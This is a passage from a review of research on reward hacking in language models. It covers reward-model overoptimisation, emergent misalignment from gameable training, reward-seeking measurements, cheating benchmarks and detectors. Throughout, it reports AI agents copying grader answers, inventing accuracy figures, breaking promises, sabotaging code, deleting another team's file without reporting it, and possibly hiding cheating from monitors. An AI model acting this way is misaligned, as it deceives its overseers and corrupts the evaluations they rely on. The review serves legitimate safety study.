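where *K* is the limit on KL divergence. The second term arises because *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to the prompt. The developer knows nothing about the rest, so the best possible result is to pick the best of those 2*pM*. The maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with their number.

Suppose one answer in a thousand is relevant to a given prompt. With 3,000 comparisons, the limit on the gain rises until best-of-n reaches about 18 samples, then stays at 2.0σ. With 300,000 comparisons, it rises until about 1,600 samples, then stays at 3.6σ. A hundred times as much data thus less than doubles the possible gain, but it justifies much stronger optimisation.

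Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. It fit closely, with R² between 97% and 99%, and did better than rules in which the gain grows in proportion to the data or to its square root. A developer can use the formula to tell when more optimisation stops being useful, but the gain it predicts levels off and never falls. The harm that Gao and colleagues saw must therefore come from something that Aouad and colleagues' model leaves out. One possible cause is that a reward model's errors grow as the answers become less like its training data.

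### Several reward models instead of one

An optimiser may find flaws in a single reward model, so a developer could train several and distrust their scores when they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of combining the scores of five reward models: taking the average, taking the lowest score, and taking the average minus a multiple of the variance. Subtracting the variance penalises answers on which the models disagree.

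Suppose four of the models score an answer at 2 and the fifth mistakenly scores it at 7, while all five score a second answer at 2.5. Averaging picks the first answer, 3 against 2.5. The cautious rule uses the lowest score, so it picks the second, 2.5 against 2. The first answer's scores have a variance of 4, and the second's have none. Subtracting half the variance from the average therefore also picks the second answer, 2.5 against 1.

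Coste and colleagues used a setup much like Gao and colleagues', with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion. They also ran a version with a quarter of the comparisons mislabelled, because human raters often disagree about that much. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, both cautious rules avoided overoptimisation with clean and noisy labels, while plain averaging overoptimised with noisy labels. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

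Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The cautious rules reduced it, but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimisation took a weight of 0.2, which also lowered performance considerably. Even if a KL penalty only acts like early stopping, as Gao and colleagues found, it can still be useful alongside an ensemble.

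Training five reward models takes more compute than training one, although all five can start from the same pretrained model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used a single model with three output layers, each giving its own score. This model reached a gold score similar to that of three separate models.

An ensemble can only help where its members' scores differ. Coste and colleagues trained all five models on the same comparisons, changing only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. If those comparisons make long answers look better than they are, all five models will probably learn to overrate them. Even the lowest score will then be too high, and the variance will stay small. The gold model may share the error, in which case the ensemble would appear to work.

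### What models learn from a score they can game

The experiments so far measure how well a model does its task. Other experiments look at what else changes when training rewards cheating.

In an early example from 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models in simple settings that rewarded various kinds of gaming, then gave them a chance to tamper with their own reward. Some did, although the earlier settings had not involved tampering. Training the models to be harmless made little difference, and training away the obvious misbehaviour did not eliminate the tampering.

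In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study that used coding environments from the company's real training. They first taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat, either through synthetic documents or in the prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning in environments where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with malicious users, and it attempted sabotage when working as a coding agent. After ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved in agentic tasks.

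One remedy, called *inoculation prompting*, was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. This suggests that the damage came from rewarding the model for something it had reason to treat as forbidden. In a related experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model on examples in which the prompt asked for cheating, and the model did not learn to cheat without being asked. However, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which inoculation prompting still led to undesirable behaviour.

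MacDiarmid and colleagues gave the model knowledge of how to cheat and chose environments where cheating worked, so their study can't show how often this would happen in an ordinary training run. It does show that training on a gameable score can have consequences well beyond the scored task.

In December 2025, Anthropic researchers released a version of Llama 3.3, an open language model with 70 billion parameters, that they had deliberately trained to exploit known biases in reward models. In tests outside its training examples, the model also favoured what reward models score highly.

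### Opposite beliefs about the grader

Cheating might spread because training teaches a model narrow tricks that happen to work elsewhere, or because the model comes to do whatever it expects to be rewarded by the *grader*, the automated process that scores its outputs. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and Apollo Research, call the second tendency *reward-seeking*. A model that always skips difficult tests is reward hacking but is not necessarily reward-seeking, and a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as the grader rewards good behaviour.

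Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a model that follows the grader and one that follows its developer behave the same way whenever the grader and developer agree. Højmark and colleagues therefore trained one copy of a model on documents describing a world in which the grader prefers one style of code and the developer prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Each set of documents contained about 20 million tokens of invented articles, memos, transcripts and similar texts. Here, a *belief* means only that the model answers and acts as if the documents were true.

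Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, define the *grader gap* for a feature of the code as

(rate when the grader prefers the feature and the other party opposes it) − (rate when the preferences are swapped)

One feature was the list comprehension, a compact way to build a list in Python. If the first copy used it in 70% of programs and the second in 20%, the grader gap would be 50 percentage points. A model that followed the developer would have a negative gap. The other two features were the choice between single and double quotation marks and the choice between two ways of handling errors. All three are matters of taste, so a model could follow the grader without writing worse code.

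In early experiments, when the documents described only one party's preference, models changed their code by about the same amount whoever the party was. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required list comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions. A model that wants to help users could similarly infer that users share the grader's taste. The documents therefore had to describe two parties and state that they disagree, which blocks this inference.

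The documents also had to avoid describing how AI models behave, since a model might imitate the description. Hu, Wright and colleagues found in preliminary work (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*) that documents discussing a model's tendency to cheat could make it cheat more or less, even if they contained no examples of cheating. Højmark and colleagues' documents described only what each party preferred.

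### Growing sensitivity during training

The main experiment used four *checkpoints*, versions saved at different stages, from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 model for capability without safety training. Højmark and colleagues compared the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and an invented European law that they expected to matter little. Covering all six pairs, with three features and both directions of preference, took 36 trained copies of each checkpoint. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

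Averaged over all the tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever party opposed it. The pairs without the grader, such as users against leadership, changed comparatively little. If the later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better or become more responsive to authority of any kind, that would probably have shown up in these pairs too. The growth was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping promises, but results were mixed on two other sets, including a standard collection of programming exercises.

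In another experiment, the documents put honesty in conflict with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then faced a coding task it could finish only with that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
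|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both conditions, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late checkpoint followed the grader far more closely. A second task, about falsifying reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

The 87% is close to the rate at which the late checkpoint broke its promise before reading any of the documents, so the documents did not make an honest model dishonest. Telling the model that the grader rewarded honesty nearly stopped it from breaking the promise. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate, probably because both repeatedly mentioned honesty. The difference between the two conditions is therefore better evidence than either rate alone.

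### Checking the measurement

To test their method on models with known preferences, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right party every time. On the other three sets of tasks, it wrongly showed the user-pleasing model leaning slightly towards the grader. The researchers think this model had learned its role poorly, and the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader. Their explanation is plausible, but the result also shows that a small measured preference for one party does not reliably indicate which party a model was trained to please.

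A more independent check used two models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained to pass coding tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. After this training, the average grader gap for list comprehensions had risen from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood already had the impression that its gpt-oss-120b model was the more strongly reward-seeking of the two. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned something broader than that behaviour.

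### Implanted beliefs and ordinary ones

A model may treat a belief it acquired from synthetic documents differently from one it formed during ordinary training. Anthropic researchers found that training on such documents only sometimes implants a genuine belief. Højmark and colleagues found that their models could often state the new preference when asked but failed to use it when writing code, so they changed the training recipe to make the information more prominent. They concede that finding no gap in a new model could mean either that it isn't reward-seeking or that the documents didn't work.

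Finetuning on millions of invented tokens could also change a model in ways unrelated to the grader, and Højmark and colleagues did not compare the models broadly before and after. Such side effects cast more doubt on the size of any one gap than on its growth between checkpoints, because every checkpoint was finetuned the same way. The evidence for that growth comes from a single training run, and mostly from short programming tasks.

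Telling the model in the prompt what the grader rewards would avoid the extra training, but capable models may recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues show a transcript in which GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between user and grader as a test and sided with the user. In another, a late o3 checkpoint was asked for a random odd number, but it noticed a stray note about a grader that rewarded even numbers and answered 4.

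Højmark and colleagues cite evidence that doesn't depend on implanted beliefs, from Anthropic's reports on two of its models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, the internal signals that distinguish easy-to-game environments from hard-to-game ones grew stronger during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

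## Behavioural tests: language-model agents offered a way to game the score

A behavioural test uses a model as its developer released it, whereas Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader. The model is given a task with a shortcut already known to the researchers, who count how often it takes the shortcut. It works as an *agent*, running commands, reading the results and writing files in a loop until it finishes or runs out of time.

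Researchers can count how often agents take a shortcut more easily when they know the shortcut in advance. On an ordinary task, a researcher who sees a high score has to reconstruct how the agent got it. But if the researcher put the answer in a particular file, software can log every attempt to open that file. Such a test misses any shortcut that nobody planted or wrote a rule for.

### One task from start to finish

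In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on tasks such as preparing data, investigating logs and speeding up programs. In one task, the agent gets a 50-megabyte log from a computer service and has to list the requests from a certain time window that produced certain errors. Doing this honestly takes about eight steps. The finished list, which belongs to the grading software, is in a nearby folder that the task description doesn't mention.

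Each run gets separate marks for correctness and integrity. For correctness, a grader outside the agent's reach recomputes the list and compares it with the agent's answer. For integrity, software checks the log of every command and file access, and flags the run if the agent read anything in the grader's folder. In one run, OpenAI's o3 model copied the finished list in two steps. The run was marked as both correct and reward hacking, whereas a test that recorded only the score would have counted it as a success. When Thaman removed the folder, the same agent solved the task honestly.

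In another task, the agent has to train a small model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero found that the visible checker never opened the model file, so it submitted an empty one with invented accuracy figures. The submission passed the visible check, but recomputing the accuracy on hidden data showed that the figures were false.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had no flagged runs on the standard tasks, but the samples were small enough that their true rates could be as high as about 1.3%. The share of runs flagged was 0.9% for GPT-4o, 6.8% for o1, 11.8% for o3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's pretraining but not its heavy reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%, which is consistent with the training experiments.

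### Shortcuts in games, terminals and data

Thaman's rules detect shortcuts that the setup happens to allow, whereas Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted shortcuts on purpose. They gave the agent text games such as Wordle and a set of files to browse. Depending on the game, the files contained the solution, the game's source code with a bug in it, or the opponent's instructions, which the agent could read or alter. Twelve models each played 21 games, in five sets of three rounds per game. On average, they used a planted shortcut in 17.2% of sets, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

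A set counts as hacked if the agent used a shortcut in any of its three rounds, so the rate per set is higher than the rate per round. If an agent used a shortcut in 6% of rounds, independently each time, about 17% of its sets would count as hacked. But the rounds were not independent. In a separate experiment with ten consecutive rounds of Wordle, a model that had used the shortcut once almost always used it again.

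Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (August 2026) applied the method to 89 programming and system-administration tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. They put each task's reference solution and tests in a folder that the agent could open, and installed software that logged any access. Without any warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. These figures are lower bounds on gaming, because the logs would not show an agent exploiting some other weakness in a task.

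In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) hid the shortcut in the data itself. Their agents had to predict a number from a table and could check their score on a public test set as often as they liked. Suppose each row is a reading from some device, and device 7 always reads 3 units higher than its other measurements would suggest. Device 7 appears in both the training data and the public test, so an agent can predict its readings in the test by averaging those in the training data. This trick doesn't work on a second, hidden test, which contains only new devices. A large gap between the public and hidden scores therefore shows that the agent relied on the trick.

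Two language-model judges decided whether each submitted solution was a reward hack. Across seven agents, 57.1% of the judges' verdicts were positive. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%. But Kimi logged no experiments in more than half of its runs, so its low rate isn't evidence of restraint. Its rate in the remaining runs was 46.8%.

The AI safety firm Gray Swan launched the newest of these tests, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with the seven lowest all from OpenAI and Anthropic models.

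| Test | Models | What counts as gaming | Rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thaman | 13 | Actions that match rules for six kinds of exploit | 0% to 13.9% |
| Roth and colleagues, text games | 12 | Using a planted shortcut in any of three rounds | 8.5% to 28.5% |
| Roth and colleagues, terminal tasks | 5 | Opening the planted solution or tests | 34.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 47.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Prasad and colleagues | 7 | Submitting a solution that judges call a hack | 20.8% to 76.1% |
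| Gray Swan | 20 | Cheating to complete an ordinary task | 0.8% to 62.8% |

### What gaming does to a published score

Developers and buyers use benchmark scores to judge what a model can do, and gaming makes those scores hard to interpret. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) at the security company Dreadnode measured the effect on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. In each of its practice puzzles, the agent must exploit a security flaw to find a hidden string. The researchers gave 22 models the same 23 puzzles and access to the internet, where people have published solutions to many of them.

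With no instruction about cheating, the models passed 210 of 506 attempts (41.5%). In 78 of those passes, the agent had looked for a published solution or for the answer in the test's own files. That leaves 132 clean passes (26.1% of all attempts). Kouremetis and colleagues call this lower figure the *solve rate* and want every benchmark to report it.

But the solve rate can understate a model's ability, because a model that looks up an answer might have been able to work it out. The table shows how many of the 23 puzzles each of four models passed under three levels of instruction, with clean passes in brackets.

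| Model | No instruction | Told not to cheat | Told that cheating means failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 (8) | 20 (20) | 14 (14) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 (15) | 17 (12) | 18 (17) |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 (15) | 17 (17) | 16 (16) |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 (2) | 11 (9) | 8 (7) |

The second column shows that Claude Opus 4.8 solved 20 puzzles honestly, so the cheating behind its 19 passes doesn't mean it was a weak model. Over all the models, the solve rate rose from 26.1% to 36.0% when the instructions told them not to cheat. Much of the 15-point gap between the original pass rate of 41.5% and solve rate of 26.1% therefore probably came from puzzles the models could have solved honestly. Without the instructions, the pass rate overstated the models' ability, but the solve rate understated it by more. Each model tried each puzzle only once per condition, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate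 that a difference of up to four puzzles could be due to chance.

A larger distortion appeared when METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, so the estimate depended on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

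| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

Counting an attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, which the Dreadnode results make doubtful. Counting it as a success assumes that it could have. Discarding the attempts assumes neither, but it left no data for several of the long tasks that the estimate most depends on. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. Instead, it concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

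The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reads the transcripts of its capability tests by hand before publishing results, to make sure that cheating has not inflated them. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports that every model tested tried to cheat in some of the cybersecurity tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates as 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. These rates include failed attempts, and AISI treats them as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some.

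### Why the rates differ so much

Four of these studies tested GPT-5.4. Its rate was 8.5% in the text games, 14.1% in AISI's tests, 50.0% on BAITBENCH and 56.5% on Cybench without instructions. The model was the same each time, so most of the sixfold difference between the lowest and highest rates must come from the tests.

Part of the variation comes from the kind of shortcut. In the text games, GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but exploited a planted bug in 28% of sets. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of sets and altered them in 6%. Roth and colleagues also ran four of their models on two older benchmarks, ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie. In ImpossibleBench, the tests contradict the task description, so an agent can pass only by writing code that special-cases the tests. All four models did this in 78% to 100% of tasks. On EvilGenie, none of them hacked more than 2%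 of tasks. GLM-5.2 opened planted files more often than the other three but had the lowest rate on ImpossibleBench, so a single number can't adequately describe a model's tendency to cheat.

Agents also take shortcuts more often when solving the task honestly is harder. Thaman made harder versions of each task, with more data and tighter limits but the same shortcuts. The typical honest solution grew from 12 steps to 23. o3's shortcut rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 0% to 1.8%. The second increase is too small to mean much alone, but none of the 13 models had a lower rate on the harder tasks. When Thaman joined tasks into chains, the rate rose sharply at the fifth step, the first that the agent could not check for itself.

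The text games showed the same pattern when Roth and colleagues allowed fewer guesses in Wordle or added disks to the Tower of Hanoi. On BAITBENCH, the rate fell from 71% with 100 rows of data to 48% with 100,000, probably because more data makes the honest pattern easier to learn. The exception was the device task, where the shortcut remained the easiest way to a high score at every data size. In AISI's most extreme case, AISI had misconfigured the task, leaving no honest solution, and the model persisted until it set off a security alert.

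Differences in instructions explain some of the gap between the two cybersecurity studies. AISI's tasks come with a defined scope and rules, while Kouremetis and colleagues' first condition had no rule about looking things up. When they added one, GPT-5.4's rate fell from 56.5% to 30.4%, and it fell to 8.7% with the strictest wording. AISI's 14.1% lies between the last two rates.

Reported rates also depend on what counts as cheating. Two earlier audits of Cybench found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis and colleagues also counted failed attempts, and they counted any search as cheating if the query named the puzzle or the competition it came from. Gray Swan's category is wider still. In one example Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was using and finished without filing a report. This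 is poor work, but it is quite different from copying an answer out of a grader's folder.

It is harder to tell how much newer models have improved. The tracker's figure is 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is 0.8%, well below the 8.5% to 56.5% that GPT-5.4 had in the four studies above. These comparisons mix models of different sizes or different kinds of test. Anthropic's models from late 2025 had a clean record on Thaman's standard tasks, but a later one, Claude Opus 4.6, had the highest rate on BAITBENCH, so a low rate on one test may not carry over to later models or other tests. AISI found no clear trend with capability and attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models.

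METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's overt cheating partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a future model showed much less overt cheating, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid detection.

### Telling the agent not to

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the instructions. In the Dreadnode study, agents tried to cheat on 33.0% of puzzles with no instruction and on 18.6% when told to solve the puzzle legitimately. The rate fell to 8.5% when agents were given a list of forbidden actions and told that the evaluation was monitored and that cheating meant automatic failure. Even then, eight of the 22 models passed at least one puzzle by cheating. Web searches became much rarer, but attempts to find the answer in the test's own files rose from 15 to 20.

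Honest performance did not fall on average. Claude Opus 4.8 may be an exception, since it solved 20 puzzles under the milder wording and only 14 under the threat, but one such drop among 22 models could be chance. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a shorter account of the study, reports that the instructions increased cheating in four models. The full paper treats those increases as noise, which is the safer reading with only one attempt per puzzle.

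Instructions worked less well on BAITBENCH. Half the runs included a rule warning against several shortcuts, including the ones planted in the data. The overall hacking rate fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%, and GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the improvement. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it barely changed the rate, which was 56.3% with the request and 55.6% without it. The agents evidently could recognise the problem. In the runs that both judges called hacks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had explicitly questioned its own method about a third of the time but submitted the result anyway.

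One explanation for the difference is how precisely the rule describes the forbidden act. Roth and colleagues tested this with four instructions of increasing precision. A general warning that the task might contain a vulnerability cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 34.5% to 15.9%. A warning about an information leak cut it to 5.7%, and an instruction not to open solutions or tests cut it to zero. But the general warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate from 47.7% to 59.8%, and the model still opened the folder in 16.3% of tasks after an instruction that named it.

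Designers can forbid only the shortcuts they have thought of, so the general warning is the more realistic test, and agents that received it still did a good deal of gaming. A precise rule can also fail when a model takes it literally. GLM-5.2 was told not to read the contents of the folder, but it ran the solution file in it and then wrote in its reasoning that the instruction prohibited reading but not running.

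If the designer can find the shortcut, removing it works better. Thaman moved the grader's files out of reach, checked intermediate steps and tightened the format of submissions. The average rate of gaming fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no change in how many tasks the agents completed. Most developers could do the same, though it takes more effort than adding a sentence to a prompt, and agents may later find subtler shortcuts.

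### Gamed, or only ambiguous?

All these rates depend on what someone decided the task allowed. In a chess replication from November 2026, an agent used a chess engine in 20 of 20 games, but in none of 5 games once the instructions defined "your own ability". With only five games, the true rate could be as high as about 45%. The change is still very large, and it suggests that the agent had counted the engine as one of its abilities under the original instructions, which a person might also have found unclear.

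Several of the tests above have this weakness. Kouremetis and colleagues gave agents a web search tool with no limits on its use, then counted searching for the solution as cheating. Roth and colleagues say the note in their planted folder indicates that agents should not explore it, but the text printed in their paper only explains what the files are for. In one such task, which had no warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. Calling that reward hacking stretches the term, since the user learns how the agent got its result and can reject it.

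BAITBENCH can also penalise agents that follow the rules, because its judges had to count a submission as reward hacking even if it came from "ordinary optimization" that ended up on a bad proxy. Averaging the old readings of device 7 is sensible if the same devices will appear in future, and without the extra rule, the agent had not been told that they wouldn't. Agents often used the public test's answers to choose between candidate models, which the instructions forbade, but the judges counted this only if it showed in the submitted solution. The benchmark therefore measures whether a solution fails on new data rather than whether the agent followed its instructions.

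AISI defines cheating more narrowly, as going outside the task's scope or doing something the rules disallow. It does not use the label to imply any intent to deceive. When AISI asked models about their cheating afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI acknowledges that some of them may have misunderstood the rules.

Stating the rule clearly and running the test again helps to distinguish gaming from a misunderstood instruction. If the behaviour disappears, as it did in the chess games, the original wording probably caused it. If it continues, ambiguity no longer explains it. The 54.0% on BAITBENCH with the warning is therefore much stronger evidence of gaming than the 60.2% without it, and the 8.5% on Cybench is stronger evidence than the 33.0%. In seven of the Cybench cases under the strictest wording, the agent referred to the rule in its reasoning and then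 broke it.

The method isn't perfect. The strictest Dreadnode instruction clarified the rule but also warned of monitoring and a penalty, so an agent that had understood the task all along might have complied only because of the threat. A fairer test would define the terms without the threat.

Some cases are clear without a second run. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was asked to measure a model's accuracy and submitted invented figures for a model that didn't exist, which isn't an answer under any reading of the instructions. The o3 run that copied the finished list is less clear, because the user wanted the list and got a correct one. That ambiguity matters a great deal for judging the agent's conduct but hardly matters for judging the benchmark score, since the copied list is no evidence that o3 could have worked through the log.

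## Detector studies: how well a gamed score can be recognised

Most tasks have no planted shortcut to watch for, and a developer with thousands of runs can't have someone read them all. Developers therefore use automatic *detectors*, which give each run a suspicion score and flag it if the score passes a threshold.

### Scoring a detector

The *true positive rate*, or sensitivity, is the share of gamed runs that the detector flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of clean runs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so neither means much alone. For example, a detector that flags every run has a sensitivity of 100%, but its false positive rate is also 100%.

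*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen gamed run gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. It doesn't depend on the threshold. Suppose two gamed runs score 90 and 60, and three clean runs score 70, 20 and 10. The gamed run scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5.

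Most of a detector's flags can be wrong when gaming is rare, even if its AUROC is good. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs are gamed, and a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 3.5%. It would flag 90 of the gamed runs and about 347 of the 9,900 clean ones, so about four in five flags would be false. If 20% of the runs were gamed, only about one in seven flags would be false.

Gamed runs can be rare. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found shortcuts in 0.9% of 4,000 coding runs when the prompt did not encourage them. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) cites METR's finding that GPT-5 gamed 18 of 789 runs, or 2.3%. METR's automatic judge missed 16.7% of gamed runs and wrongly flagged 4.6% of clean ones. At those rates, it would raise 15 correct alarms and about 35 false ones on the 789 runs.

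Such a detector still saves a lot of work. In the 1% example, someone who reads the 437 flagged runs finds 90 gamed ones, while 437 runs picked at random would contain about four. But if the developer punished or discarded every flagged run, most of those runs would be honest. Choosing a threshold means choosing how many false alarms to accept. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of innocent runs.

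### A second measure that the agent cannot see

As on BAITBENCH, a hidden second test may expose an agent that has gamed the first. Gabor and colleagues gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard programming problems and hid 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten. A program that stores the visible answers should pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones.

Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. Seven were reward hacks, and three were crude heuristics, such as code that returns the most common answer for any large input. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. In three cases, a heuristic from Claude Code passed both the visible and hidden tests because the test cases for that problem were too similar. Claude Code also sometimes hard-coded only a few answers and failed the visible tests, so a search limited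 to submissions that passed them would have missed those attempts.

A second test also cannot expose a correct answer that the agent got in a forbidden way, like the list that o3 copied from the grader's folder. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to match records in a telecom dataset. It found the hidden answers online and passed all ten tests, so it got the same score as an agent that did the work honestly.

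### Distance from a trusted policy

Comparing a policy's behaviour with that of a trusted one avoids the need for a second test. After finding that larger networks could suddenly switch to harmful strategies, Pan and colleagues tried to detect the switch without using the true reward. They chose a small or medium-sized network with acceptable results as the *trusted policy*. At regular steps in a run by an unknown policy, they compared the probabilities the two policies gave each action in that situation.

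One of their measures was the Hellinger distance, which is half the sum of (√*p* − √*q*)² over all actions, where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the trusted policy and the policy being tested assign to an action. Suppose the trusted policy merges onto the highway with probability 0.9 and waits with probability 0.1. The distance is about 0.01 for a policy that merges with probability 0.8, and 0.4 for one that merges with probability 0.1. The detector then takes either the average or the range of the distances over the run.

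Across five traffic and epidemic tasks, the detectors' AUROC ran from 0.45, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.89. Each of the three detectors fell below 0.6 on at least one task. In the epidemic task, the average Hellinger distance scored 0.60 and its range scored 0.88, but in one of the traffic tasks the average did better, so someone without labelled examples wouldn't know which to use. The samples were also very small. The epidemic task had six problematic policies and seven acceptable ones, which makes 42 pairs, so ranking one pair differently changes the AUROC by about 0.024.

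The method is also inherently limited because it measures how much a policy differs from the trusted one, not whether the difference is harmful. A policy that honestly improves on the trusted one will look just as suspicious as one that games the score.

### A language model as judge

Most recent detectors are language models that use the record of a run, or *transcript*, to classify whether the agent gamed the task. Gabor and colleagues tested this on 308 submissions, 12 of which they had classed as reward hacks. GPT-5 missed two and wrongly flagged three. Both misses involved a problem with a faulty test case. This is a good result on short programs. However, apart from spot checks, people reviewed only submissions that some method had already flagged, so these figures would not include gaming that every method missed.

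*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, October 2026) is a much larger comparison. It combined material from eleven public datasets, 92,761 rows in all, under one set of labels, and tested judges on 5,021 cases from six of those datasets. Each case is a task and one response, either a single answer or a long record of tool use. The judges, which had no special training for this, gave a percentage chance that the response was a reward hack, and 50 or more counted as a flag.

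| Judge | AUROC, all cases together | False positive rate | Accuracy on multi-turn tool use | Accuracy on other cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

A sixth judge, Grok 4.1 Fast, also reached 0.960, but its provider withdrew it before it had scored one of the datasets.

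Qwen 3.5 Flash was right 93.1% of the time, which corresponds to a sensitivity of about 90%. It therefore has the same error rates as the detector in the 1% example above, where four alarms in five were false. About half of the benchmark's cases are gamed, so accuracy on it is a poor guide to performance where gaming is rare. If only 1% of cases were gamed, a detector that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

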